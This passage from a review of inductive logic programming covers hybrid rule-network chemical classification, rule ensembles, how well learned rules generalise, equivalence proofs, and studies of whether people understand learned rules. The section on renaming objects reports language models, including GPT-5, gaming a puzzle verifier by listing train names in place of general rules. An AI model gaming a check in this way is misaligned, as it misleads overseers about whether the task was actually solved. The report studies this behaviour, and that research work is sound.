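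They describe the list as keeping most of the ensemble's predictive power, which implies some loss. Fidelity, meaning how closely the list's predictions match the ensemble's, matters if the ensemble stays in use and the list is only a surrogate, but not if the list replaces the ensemble. Bonasera and Carrizosa observe that earlier studies of this kind reported accuracy and neglected fidelity, so those studies were in effect testing replacements.

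Relational data such as knowledge graphs come with predicates too, and rules can perform about as well as neural networks on them, as AnyBURL did against CompGCN on Freebase. The gap is clearer for raw signals, where NeurRL's rules scored about five points lower on average than the network they came from. We would expect this from the reply to Rudin, since NeurRL had to invent its own predicates from the signal. But these few comparisons use different measures and different competing models, so they can't establish how much accuracy rules generally lose on each kind of data.

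### HyDI: rules for some classes, a network for the rest

*HyDI* compares rules and a network on the same molecules, then combines the two. The task is to assign molecules to classes in ChEBI, a chemical database whose classes form a hierarchy. Methanol, for example, belongs to "primary alcohol" and to every class above it, up to "organic molecular entity". The dataset has 51,670 molecules and 1,808 classes, each with at least 25 molecules. Of these classes, 825 are leaf classes, which have no smaller classes below them in the dataset.

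A graph neural network predicts all 983 classes that aren't leaves. If every class had its own rule, errors would compound from level to level. If each rule found 95% of the members of its class, and a molecule had to pass ten levels, only about 60% of the molecules that should pass would get through (0.95 to the tenth power).

For each leaf class, Popper learned from a sample of up to 200 positive and 200 negative examples. The negatives came mostly from closely related classes, so the rules had to capture fine distinctions. Popper ran once with the ordinary MDL cost, once with each false negative counted three times, and once with each false positive counted three times. The weights changed the result for 6β-hydroxy steroids, where neither weighted run found the short rule shown above. With false negatives weighted more, the learned rule matched every member of the class in the test data,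 but 40% of the molecules it matched didn't belong. With false positives weighted more, the rule matched only true members but missed a third of them.

HyDI then compared the rules with the network on validation data, which neither had trained on, and used whichever had the higher F1. Ties went to the rules. In the end, rules predicted 314 of the leaf classes and the network predicted the other 511. On the test data, the average F1 per class was as follows:

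| Classes predicted by | Number of classes | Network alone | HyDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, false negatives weighted more | 260 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| Rules, equal weights | 24 | 0.674 | 0.481 |
| Rules, false positives weighted more | 30 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| The network | 1,494 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| All classes | 1,808 | 0.737 | 0.731 |

The overall loss is only 0.6 points mainly because the network still handles 83% of the classes. On the 314 classes that use rules, the average loss is about 3.5 points. The loss would be larger if every leaf class used rules, because HyDI uses them only where they did at least as well as the network in validation.

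Rules chosen for matching the network did worse because the smallest classes have only two or three positive examples in the validation data. With so few examples, a poor rule can match the network by luck, and the tie-breaking favours it. The decline was largest for the 24 classes with equal weights. They include some that no rule in this language could capture, such as bioconjugates, which chemists don't define by their structure.

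Rules cover 17% of all classes and 38% of leaf classes. *HyDI* gives no figure for the share of individual predictions that come from rules. For positive predictions, that share is probably below 17%, because leaf classes tend to be small and every molecule in a leaf class also belongs to all the classes above it.

The explanations are also incomplete. Each rule covers only the last step of a classification, deciding whether a molecule already placed in the parent class also belongs to the leaf class. For example, when HyDI classifies a molecule as a pyrazole, the explanation highlights two neighbouring nitrogen atoms joined by an aromatic bond in a drawing of the molecule, but it doesn't show why the network had already classified the molecule as a diazole.

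### Combining several rule sets

Averaging many models often improves accuracy, and the same trick works on rule sets. Liu and Cropper (2025), in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, exploit the fact that Popper finds a series of better and better rule sets as it runs. Instead of keeping only the last one, they save each rule set that is at least as good as the best so far, and let them all vote. Each gets a weight proportional to

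$$(\text{share of training examples it classifies correctly})^2 \times e^{-0.0017 \times \text{MDL cost}}$$

and the ensemble predicts "positive" if the rule sets that do so hold at least half of the total weight. This adds less than 1% to the running time.

Liu and Cropper tested 37 tasks with three criteria each and report an average gain of 4 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from a criterion that first minimises false negatives and often overfits. The ensemble raised its accuracy by 11.8 points, to 71%. With MDL the gain was 0.5 points, to 85%, and with the criterion that minimises errors and then size it was 0.2 points, to 78%. Someone using the first criterion would gain more by switching to MDL than by combining rule sets. (MDL's lead over error minimisation here reverses the ranking in Hocquette and Cropper's averages, but the tasks are different and Popper had only an hour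 for each.)

They didn't measure the effect on readability, but an example shows what to expect. Suppose Popper saves three rule sets while learning from 1,000 examples:

| Rule set | Atoms | Errors | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 200 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 15 | 150 | 0.33 |
| Final | 20 | 100 | 0.40 |

The reader now has 45 atoms to study instead of 20. Worse, the two weaker rule sets can outvote the best one, since together they hold 0.60 of the weight. If they classify a molecule as toxic and the best one doesn't, the ensemble predicts "toxic" even though its most accurate rule set contains no proof of it. Explaining the prediction then requires a proof from each of the other two, the weights, and the reason two proofs were enough. The ensemble's rules are still readable and its explanation can still be exact, but with MDL the ensemble gains only half a point of accuracy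 in return for all this extra reading.

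## Do learned rules hold on cases unlike the training examples?

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test cases that researchers drew from the same source as the training examples. Users usually want more than that. Someone who learns `grandparent` from one family will want to apply it to other families, to larger ones, and perhaps to records that somebody else keeps in a different way. Each of these needs its own test:

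| Test | In the family example | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | Hold back some pairs from the same family | The rules are usually right on cases like the training data |
| New objects, same relations | Use a family of different people | The rules don't depend on particular names |
| Larger or longer cases | Ask about ancestors ten generations back | The rules work beyond the sizes in the training data |
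| A changed setting | Use a register that counts step-parents as parents | The rules still work after that particular change |

### How many examples are enough?

For new examples of the same kind, learning theory offers a guarantee. Suppose a learner has a finite set $H$ of candidate rule sets and picks one that fits all $m$ training examples. Call a rule set bad if it is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad rule set is right on one random example with a probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and on all $m$ with a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rule sets, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

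$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a million candidate rule sets and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the right side is $(\ln 1{,}000{,}000 + \ln 20) / 0.05 \approx 336.2$, so 337 examples are enough. The learner then has at least a 95% chance of choosing a rule set that is wrong on at most 5% of cases.

The number of examples needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of $|H|$. The bound is 408 examples for the 35 million rule sets in the earlier count of family rules, and about 660 for the 11 trillion. A huge search space therefore increases the computation needed much more than the number of examples.

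The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct, that some candidate fits them all, and that the user chose the candidates before looking at the data. It also assumes that the examples are independent, which is often untrue of relational data. Nine people in one family form 81 ordered pairs, but a single unusual marriage affects many of them, so these pairs are much less informative than 81 pairs from different families. If some labels are wrong, the usual bound divides by $2\varepsilon^2$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and the million candidates need about 3,500 examples. With that many examples, each rule set's training error is probably within five percentage points of its true error.

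None of this applies to a changed setting, because $\varepsilon$ measures errors on cases from the same source as the training examples. Suppose all the training families come from a register that traces only the female line. The rule that a grandparent is a mother's mother is never wrong there, so no number of examples from it will reveal a problem. In a register of both parents, the rule misses three of the four kinds of grandparent.

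### Renaming the objects

An easy way to test whether a rule depends on particular objects is to rename them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles that require a rule for telling eastbound trains from westbound ones. They ran each answer on the original puzzle and on a copy with the trains and cars renamed. A rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" gives the right labels on both, while a list of the eastbound trains works only on the original.

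Some models produced lists instead of general rules, more often on hard puzzles. The team counted 40 such answers in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. One of GPT-5's answers looked like a rule, but its body only listed individual cars by name.

An ILP system can rule out such answers with a language bias that forbids names in rules. A rule without names always passes the renaming test, so for most ILP systems, passing doesn't show that a rule is right, and the rule about a mother's mother would pass too.

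### From short cases to long ones

A recursive rule can work on cases longer than any in the training data because nothing in it refers to length. For example, a program can define ancestors with two rules, that a parent is an ancestor and that a parent of an ancestor is an ancestor. The first rule makes the program right about people one generation apart. If the program is right about everyone $n$ generations apart, the second rule makes it right about everyone $n+1$ generations apart, so the two rules together cover every distance.

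In one small example, the block-stacking robot's recursive rule also worked for taller towers. In the same test, Borys and Stepanova gave the robot new blocks and closed off the building sites it had used in training. They also found that a robot could reach its goal with rules that did not exactly match the correct ones, so a finished tower doesn't prove that the rules are right.

Neural networks can learn short cases perfectly and fail on slightly longer ones. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance by length 50. None of the 19 Transformer runs that fitted their training lengths extrapolated to longer inputs, but 12 of 19 LSTM runs did. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and applies the same weights at every step, so this result fits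 the explanation for recursive rules, which also repeat one step as often as the input requires. But repeating a step isn't enough if the network learned the wrong step, as in the other seven LSTM runs.

Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, compared logic rules with language models directly. They used short stories about families, each followed by a question about how two of the people are related. Popper learned rules for combining two relations, such as that a father's sister is an aunt, from stories that need only one such combination. A program can answer a question about a longer chain by applying these rules repeatedly. In one set-up the language model answered alone. In another it only extracted the facts from the story, and the program combined them:

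| Correct answers, by number of links in the chain | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89% | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 with rules | 93% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B alone | 57% | 44% | 26% | 19% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B with rules | 75% | 71% | 57% | 47% |

The rules helped more as the chains got longer, though accuracy still fell. The rules are just as correct on the ninth link as on the second, so the decline must come mostly from GPT-5.4 misreading the stories. If it misread 4% of the facts, it would get all nine facts in a nine-link chain right about 69% of the time (0.96⁹), close to the measured 70%.

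Chen and Ma filled the gaps in Popper's rules from a table of correct answers, so the comparison shows how well a complete set of rules extrapolates, but not whether Popper would have found all of them. Also, nobody trained the general-purpose language models on short chains for this comparison, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's best model.

The same limit applies to images. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, trained a digit recogniser together with a logic program that adds up a row of handwritten digits. A correct addition program works on a row of any length, but a recogniser that reads about 99% of digits correctly would read a row of 100 without a mistake only 37% of the time.

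Tests on larger cases can also be too easy. Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, trained networks to decide whether one node of a graph can reach another in at most six steps. In their largest test graphs, with 500 nodes, the right answer was always yes, so a rule that always outputs yes would have scored 100%.

### When several rules fit equally well

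A learner has to find the recursive rule before it can extrapolate, and the examples may not favour it. Suppose no pair in the training data is more than two generations apart. This rule set fits:

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

So does this one:

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
```

The recursive and non-recursive definitions of ancestor both have five atoms, are easy to read, and contain only true rules. Adam is Hugo's great-grandfather, but only the recursive definition makes him Hugo's ancestor. Both definitions get the same minimum description length score, and Popper guarantees only a smallest solution, so it could return either. With one training example three generations apart, the non-recursive definition would need another rule and grow to nine atoms, making the recursive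 one smaller.

When candidate rules differ in length, choosing the shorter one often helps on new cases. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) built puzzles from short hidden formulas. Each puzzle shows several small worlds of about 5 to 12 objects and marks the objects that satisfy the formula. After language models had answered, Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each puzzle. Among GPT-5.4's answers that were correct on the original worlds, those about as short as the hidden formula or shorter exactly matched the new worlds 93% of the time, compared with 25% for longer answers. Harder puzzles might attract longer answers, so Batzoglou also compared different correct answers to the same puzzle. Compact answers matched 87% of the new worlds, and bloated ones matched 13%.

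Short rules had a much bigger advantage on these puzzles than on Hocquette and Cropper's tasks, where breaking ties by size slightly lowered average accuracy. This is probably because the puzzles' hidden formulas are short by design. The result shows that long answers tend to be wrong when the true formula is short, but it isn't evidence that the true rules in medicine or chemistry are short.

Short formulas can also fail on new cases when the examples rule out too few wrong answers. In another version of the puzzles, a formula must match some worlds exactly and must not match others exactly, a test that many wrong formulas pass. In this version, even formulas of about the right size matched only 7% to 17% of the new worlds that they should have matched.

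Ties between rules that fit the same examples also matter in practice. In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that learn unstated household rules from yes-or-no feedback. In their opening example, a robot puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone says "Not there." The rule could be to keep drinks away from laptops or away from table edges. If the laptop is then moved to the middle of the table, the first rule allows the glass in its original spot, but the second still forbids it.

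The team compared Popper with other learners at 150 simulated sites. A robot earned 1 point for an acceptable action, lost 1 for an unacceptable one and got 0 for holding off. When every job was a new scene, Popper scored 0.075 points per job less (95% interval 0.034 to 0.115) than a method that combines the predictions of many ready-made rules, a memory and a simple statistical model. When about 62% of the jobs repeated an earlier scene, Popper scored 0.545, and a memory that relies on the most similar past scenes scored 0.592.

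The team later noticed that when several programs were equally good, Popper's choice among them depended on Python's hash seed, a random number that can change the order in which Python code goes through its data. They had not fixed the seed in the comparison, so running Popper again on the same feedback could produce different rules. The interval of 0.034 to 0.115 doesn't account for that variation, and they have not repeated the comparison with a fixed seed. They discarded a separate study of safety, partly because of the same problem.

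Fixing the seed would make the result repeatable, but wouldn't make the chosen rule more likely to be right. Showing the user all the tied rules would be more useful, as would asking about a case where the rules give different answers, such as a spot near the edge of the table but far from the laptop. The mixture of rules gets some of this benefit automatically, since it can keep several rules until the feedback distinguishes between them. This may partly explain why it did better than Popper.

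Mistakes in perception, as well as ties, caused errors in new scenes. In another of the team's studies, a method that combined rules with a statistical model scored 0.551 when it had to perceive each scene and 0.682 when it received the true facts. A robot that knew the household rule would have scored 0.861.

### When the setting changes

In the CRAFT experiments, new scenes follow the same household rule as earlier ones. The team also changed the rule halfway through without telling the robot, which made the task much harder. In the main study's repeated scenes, their best method scored 0.650 while the rule stayed fixed but only 0.298 after it changed. Simple memory scored lower than this method before the change but slightly higher afterward, at 0.317.

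In a separate demonstration, the right place for a bowl was a white plate for the first six jobs and a blue plate from the seventh on. The robot had learned the white-plate rule well, so it kept using the white plate and made three wrong placements. It never asked for help because its confidence fell only to about 0.84, still above the threshold for asking. The earlier feedback had been correct, but it made the robot confident in a rule that no longer applied.

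A test of whether learned rules still hold after a change covers only the change the tester picks, such as a new rule, new equipment or a different population. Zhang and colleagues regard reliable recovery from unannounced changes as unsolved.

### Checking the rule instead of its predictions

All these tests cover only a sample of a rule's predictions. Researchers can also examine the rule itself, which is easiest if someone already knows the correct rule.

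Cornelio and Thost (2019), in *RuDaS*, generated artificial data from known rules so that learned rules could be compared with them. They argued that real knowledge graphs are poor tests because they are incomplete and come without such rules. In one of their examples, the rule that a company's chief executive is male may fit most of the facts in a knowledge graph and still be false of the world. Their 196 datasets contain between 2 and 12 rules each. To test how learners handle gaps and noise, the datasets leave out 20% to 40% of what follows from the rules and include irrelevant facts.

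Newer benchmarks are larger or harder. SLR-Bench, the source of the train puzzles, has 19,000 tasks across 20 levels of difficulty, and each task has a hidden rule. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) generates the tasks automatically but scores an answer by whether it labels the given trains correctly, not by whether it matches the hidden rule, which is how a list of train names could pass. The puzzles in *INDUCTION* come closer to testing whether a system recovers the rule because they include new worlds. They are also still difficult for conventional search. The best symbolic method solved 66% of the fully observed ones. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) has since made a harder set of 300 from the 375 fully observed puzzles, mainly by removing those that existing systems solved consistently.

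Comparing a learned rule with the known one word by word is too strict, since the same rule can take many forms. A proof of equivalence avoids this problem by showing that two rules give the same answer on every possible input. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, used such proofs to check rules taken from a neural network that learns a puzzle's constraints from solved examples. On small Sudoku grids, the network solved 99.89% of the test puzzles, but rounding its weights gave rules that solved none. The team found a better way to decode the weights and proved the resulting rules equivalent to the human-written ones on Sudoku, addition, counting and parity (whether a count is odd or even).

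The decoded rules solved every Sudoku in the test, while the network failed on some. The rules are therefore correct for Sudoku but do not accurately describe the network, which sometimes gives a different answer.

That work covers problems with a fixed number of yes-or-no variables, while Hara and Watanabe prove equivalence for families and graphs of any finite size. Their method extracts a formula from a trained network, proves that the two always agree, and then proves that the formula is equivalent to the intended rule. In 108 of 140 attempts across 14 tasks, the network made no mistakes on the validation and test data, and the method proved 96 of these networks correct. At least two of the other 12 were wrong. They counted a node's outgoing links only if the graph contained a node that wasn't red. The test data didn't reveal this error, which appears only in graphs where every node is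 red. At least one of the 12 was correct, but the automatic check could not prove it.

For programs that process sequences, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) gives proofs that hold for inputs of any length, including for multiplication of binary and decimal numbers. According to the paper, Payani and Fekri's 2019 system, which learned recursive rules, had neither such proofs nor tests on longer inputs.

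But proving that a learned rule is equivalent to the right one requires already knowing the right one, so such proofs are mainly a way to evaluate learning methods. When nobody knows the right rule, it may still be possible to prove that the learned rule has some of the properties it should have, such as that nobody is their own grandparent, but this is a much weaker check. In 20 runs of a smaller experiment by Hara and Watanabe, the learner could use feedback from a checker that tested only general properties. The checker accepted the rules from all 20 runs, but 12 of them were wrong.

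In most real applications, the only option left is to ask an expert to read the rules. People can judge a rule fairly consistently if they know the correct one. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), two people compared 99 stated rules with the true ones on a three-point scale, and their agreement was 0.795, where 1 is perfect. But an expert reviewing a newly learned rule has no correct rule to compare it with, and both definitions of an ancestor would look correct.

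Whether an expert finds an error in learned rules can depend on which cases the expert tries. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) uses a guessing game in which players propose examples to find a hidden category. If a player's guess is too narrow, every example that fits the guess also fits the hidden category, so only an example outside the guess can reveal the mistake. Similarly, every pair that the non-recursive rules classify as ancestor and descendant really is one, so the expert can find the error only by asking about a pair that the rules reject, such as Adam and Hugo.

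## Do people understand learned rules and decide better with them?

An expert has to understand a learned rule before reviewing it. People can feel that they understand a rule and still apply it wrongly, so researchers have tested what people can do with learned rules rather than only asking whether the rules make sense.

### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed three criteria for learning systems. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules. The ultra-strong criterion also requires it to teach its rules to people, who must then outperform people who studied the data alone.

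ILP systems meet the strong criterion by design. According to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, nobody had shown that any system met the ultra-strong criterion, mainly because there was no way to measure whether a person understands a logic program. They based their measure on school reading tests, in which a pupil reads a passage and answers questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a rule set as the mean accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the rules briefly, without looking at them again.

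Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison in Michie's ultra-strong criterion into a number, the explanatory effect:

$$\text{explanatory effect} = \text{mean score with the machine's explanation} - \text{mean score without it}$$

Two groups of people study the same examples, but only one also gets an explanation. If the group without the explanation then classifies 60% of new cases correctly and the group with it classifies 75% correctly, the explanation's effect is 15 percentage points. The effect is zero if people work out the rule just as well by themselves, however readable the explanation is. If people do worse with the explanation, the effect is negative and the explanation is harmful.

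### Family relations under other names

The 2018 paper reports two experiments. In the first, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog, worked with four relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs called each of these relations `p`. Half of each student's programs used an invented predicate, `p1`, for "parent". Some students saw `father` and `mother` in the programs, and others saw meaningless names, as in this version of `grandparent`:

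```
p(X, Y)  :- p1(X, Z), p1(Z, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- q1(X, Y).
p1(X, Y) :- q2(X, Y).
```

For each relation, the students answered seven questions, such as whether `p` holds between two particular people. They also had to suggest a meaningful name for `p`. Those who found the right name scored higher on every relation:

| Relation | Mean score out of 7, right name | Mean score out of 7, wrong name |
|---|---|---|
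| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46 students) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) |

The few students who suggested no name did worst. Naming a relation may help people reason about it, since someone who recognises the relation as "grandparent" no longer has to work through the rules. But students who had to think of a name before answering the questions did no better than those who named the relation afterwards. This suggests finding the name is mostly a sign of understanding rather than a cause of it.

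Ancestor was the hardest relation, although its program is short. Without the invented predicate it has 10 atoms, compared with 32 for great-grandparent. Averaged over all the students and both versions of each program, the score was about 4.2 for ancestor and 6.2 for great-grandparent, so the number of atoms did not predict which of the two programs people would understand better. The difference is probably due to recursion, but tiredness may also have contributed, because every student got the relations in the same order, with ancestor last.

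Muggleton and colleagues expected invented predicates to help with great-grandparent, the relation whose program they shorten most. In general, the invented predicate did not help. They found some sign of the expected benefit, but only among students who saw meaningless names and answered the questions before naming the relation. Those students gave about 1.6 more correct answers with the invented predicate (p = 0.09). This is weak evidence because there were four combinations of names and question order. Even if invented predicates made no difference, the chance of a p-value that low in at least one of the four would be about 31%.

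The page with the first question showed the program again, even though the definition of comprehensibility does not allow a second look. The scores therefore reflect how well students can use a rule they can see more than how well they remember it.

### A rule that students could apply but not find

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the family tree as facts about invented chemicals and renamed the grandparent relation "exothermic". Metagol learned four rules for this relation from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 students from the same university with a good background in Prolog and logic.

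One group of 22 students got the same examples and tried to write down the rule themselves. Thirteen made an attempt and one succeeded. The group then took a seven-question test, read Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same kind. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, read the rules and took only the second test. These are the mean scores without the student who found the rule, who got full marks both times:

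| | Before seeing the rules | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Went straight to the rules | no test | 4.33 |

Practice may explain part of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, since the same students took two similar tests. Comparing 1.76 with the other group's 4.33 avoids this problem because both are first-test scores. The explanatory effect is then about 2.6 questions out of seven, or 2.3 if we put the successful student back in. Given how much individual scores varied, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

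However, 1.76 is lower than guessing would produce. Five of the seven questions are yes-or-no, so a student who guessed on those five would average 2.5. Many students presumably declined to answer, so part of the improvement may come from a greater willingness to answer.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It does show that people can apply some rules that they could not have found from the same examples. But much of the difficulty came from the disguise. In the family experiment, 50 of the 78 students recognised a grandparent from the rules. The chemistry students, like a scientist who studies new data, had no familiar concept to recognise.

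### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues used a game to look for both harmful and helpful explanations. They began with noughts and crosses, in three trials with university students, schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. The team then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

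An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two, with more readable names, is:

```
win_in_two(A, B) :- move(A, B), double_threat(B).
double_threat(B) :- number_of_pairs(B, me, 2),
                    number_of_pairs(B, opponent, 0).
```

A pair is two of the three territories in a winning combination, with the third still free. The rule is to move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none, because your opponent can block only one pair. To win in three moves, you make one pair, your opponent blocks it, and you then make two more.

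Participants saw these rules as sentences and pictures about particular positions, not as code. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more and then faced 15 new ones. During training, both groups learned which moves were right, but only one group got explanations. Of the 90 online workers, the team analysed the 58 whose starting scores were close to average, 29 in each group. Explanations made no difference in positions winnable in one move. The group with explanations did better in positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028), but that group's performance fell after the explanations in positions winnable in three (p = 0.005).

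To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a cognitive window, which sets two limits on a useful explanation. One concerns how hard the rules are to learn. The team assumes that people learn rules by searching through possible programs, much as Metagol does. If there are $m$ templates for a rule, each with up to $j$ conditions, and $p$ predicates to put in them, the number of possible programs with $n$ rules is

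$$m^n \, p^{(1+j)n}$$

The Island Game rules use four templates, two predicates and up to two conditions, so there are $32^n$ possible programs with $n$ rules. That is 1,024 programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. According to the conjecture, every group of people has a limit on the number of programs it can search, and an explanation that exceeds the limit does harm.

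The other limit concerns the effort of using a rule, which the team estimates by writing out everything a person would have to keep in mind while applying it and counting the symbols. For example, a board with nine territories counts as 10 symbols, and working out a single move on one board counts as 34. An explanation can't help if applying the explained rule takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game.

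The results fit this explanation. The rule for winning in one move describes what anybody would do anyway, so it saves no effort. The rule for winning in two moves is short and saves effort. The rule for winning in three also saves effort, but it takes seven clauses to write out in full. Participants seem to have learned only part of it, and following part of a plan can be worse than having no plan.

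But the team used the same participants to estimate the limit on learning. When some of them described their strategies in writing, online workers rarely got beyond two clauses of the longest rule, and students rarely beyond four. The window therefore explains the results after the fact, and a new experiment would have to show that it can predict them. It also seems odd to count the programs a learner might search through when the explanation supplies the right one, and a simpler account would be that people forget long instructions.

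The written answers are another reason for doubt. When online workers described how to win in two moves, 2 of 37 answers were of high quality in the group given explanations, and 1 of 33 in the group without them. Explanations had improved that skill, yet almost nobody could say what they had learned. In a trial with 13 students, more of the written answers were good, but explanations had no clear effect on performance.

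### Teaching people to sort

A rule that is too long to take in at once can be taught in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with merge sort, a method computers use to order lists. It repeatedly merges two short sorted lists into a longer one by comparing their first remaining items and taking the smaller. An ILP system needs three rules to define sorting if it has already learned to merge, and five if it hasn't. The researchers expected that people would also benefit from learning to merge before learning to sort.

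Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and half learned to sort first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging that came from the learned rules, and others only found out whether their answers were right. The score for a sorted list was its rank correlation with the correct order, which is 1 for a perfect answer. The team recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose results on a reasoning test were close to average.

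Learning to merge first clearly improved sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted no benefit for merging, because the learned rules take no less effort than merging with the basic operations. The merging result only weakly supports the cognitive window, because a real benefit could easily go undetected in groups of about 20.

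The researchers credit the explanations with changing how people sort. They matched each person's comparisons to standard sorting methods. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, 7 used something like quicksort (an efficient method that splits a list around one of its items) at least once in training, and 13 did so in the final test. Their quicksort-like answers scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for their other answers.

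This evidence is weaker than it looks because the training had four sorting problems and the test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to use quicksort "at least once" in the test. If each person had used it on 17.5% of problems throughout, the group's average in training, we would expect about 11 of the 20 to use it at least once in training and 16 in the test. The share of answers that resembled quicksort rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. People who saw no explanations also changed their methods. In one of those groups, the number who used a form of merge sort rose from 2 to 9 out of 20.

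### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game and sorting studies, researchers wrote sentence templates by hand to turn the learned rules into explanations. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead. The task was to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. An ILP system learned from example circuits to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. Two language models specialised for code described the learned programs in English, another model turned the descriptions into an explanation, and three models graded the result.

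The graders rated these explanations above those that a language model wrote without the code models. The team also ran the method on the learned rules from the Island Game and sorting studies, and the graders preferred its explanations to the hand-made templates shown to people in those studies. The templates had helped people to win in two moves, so this preference was already a reason to be wary of the grades.

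High grades did not guarantee that an explanation was correct. One explanation relied on a method that fails for many circuits but received 6, 8 and 9 from the three graders. The researchers therefore read the top quarter of explanations themselves and chose ones without such errors for the human trial.

They recruited 150 people online and analysed 144. Forty learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also got the language models' explanations, and 42 got short explanations written by an expert. Everyone then chose tests in 15 problems, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching for a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three. The score depends on how much a test is expected to reveal. If a test separates a share $p$ of the equally likely faults from the rest, it yields

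$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, and one that separates a single fault from the other seven yields 0.54. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test in each problem earned 1.

The three groups did not differ significantly in circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The models' explanations gave people no detectable advantage over learning by themselves, and overall neither did the expert's.

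The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. Among them, those with the expert's explanations did better on circuits than both those who learned alone (p = 0.046) and those with the models' explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, about one standard deviation. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they also divided participants by reading time and analyzed harder problems separately. With so many ways to divide 144 people, some differences will appear by chance.

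If the difference is real, length is a plausible reason for it. The expert explained how to choose the best test in 38 words, while the language model used roughly 300, with headings, four named strategies and a five-step procedure. The graders were told to look for depth, creativity and detail as well as clarity, so they rewarded qualities that may have made the text harder to use. The models involved are now more than a year old. Newer ones might write better explanations, but higher grades from other models would not be evidence that they do.

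### What to leave out

Shorter explanations aren't always better. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, compared two ways to shorten a proof, using rules they designed themselves instead of learned ones. In one example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. Flowers that grow in water or mud need water. If every flower in the study has spiky leaves, an explanation can drop that condition. It can also merge "grows in water" and "grows in mud" into "grows in water or mud".

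Participants saw two explained examples for each kind of plant and then classified six new examples without explanations. Merging details made their answers more accurate, and removing details helped them answer faster. Merging gives the reader information that a single proof lacks. The full explanation for a flower in water doesn't mention mud, so a reader who then sees a flower in mud has to guess.

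Both methods depend on a fixed set of cases. Saribatur and colleagues worked out which details were irrelevant using all the plants in the study, including those in the test, so a shortened explanation could not mislead anyone about those plants. Outside the study, someone who had not been told about spiky leaves would misclassify a smooth-leaved flower.

The best format is also unsettled. Muggleton and colleagues review one study that found people work faster and more accurately with decision tables than with other common formats, and another that found people understand independent rules better than a list in which each rule applies only if the ones above it don't. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which had 340 people predict a model's outputs, notes that earlier studies disagree about whether rules or weighted sums of factors are easier to use.

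### Applying a rule and checking one

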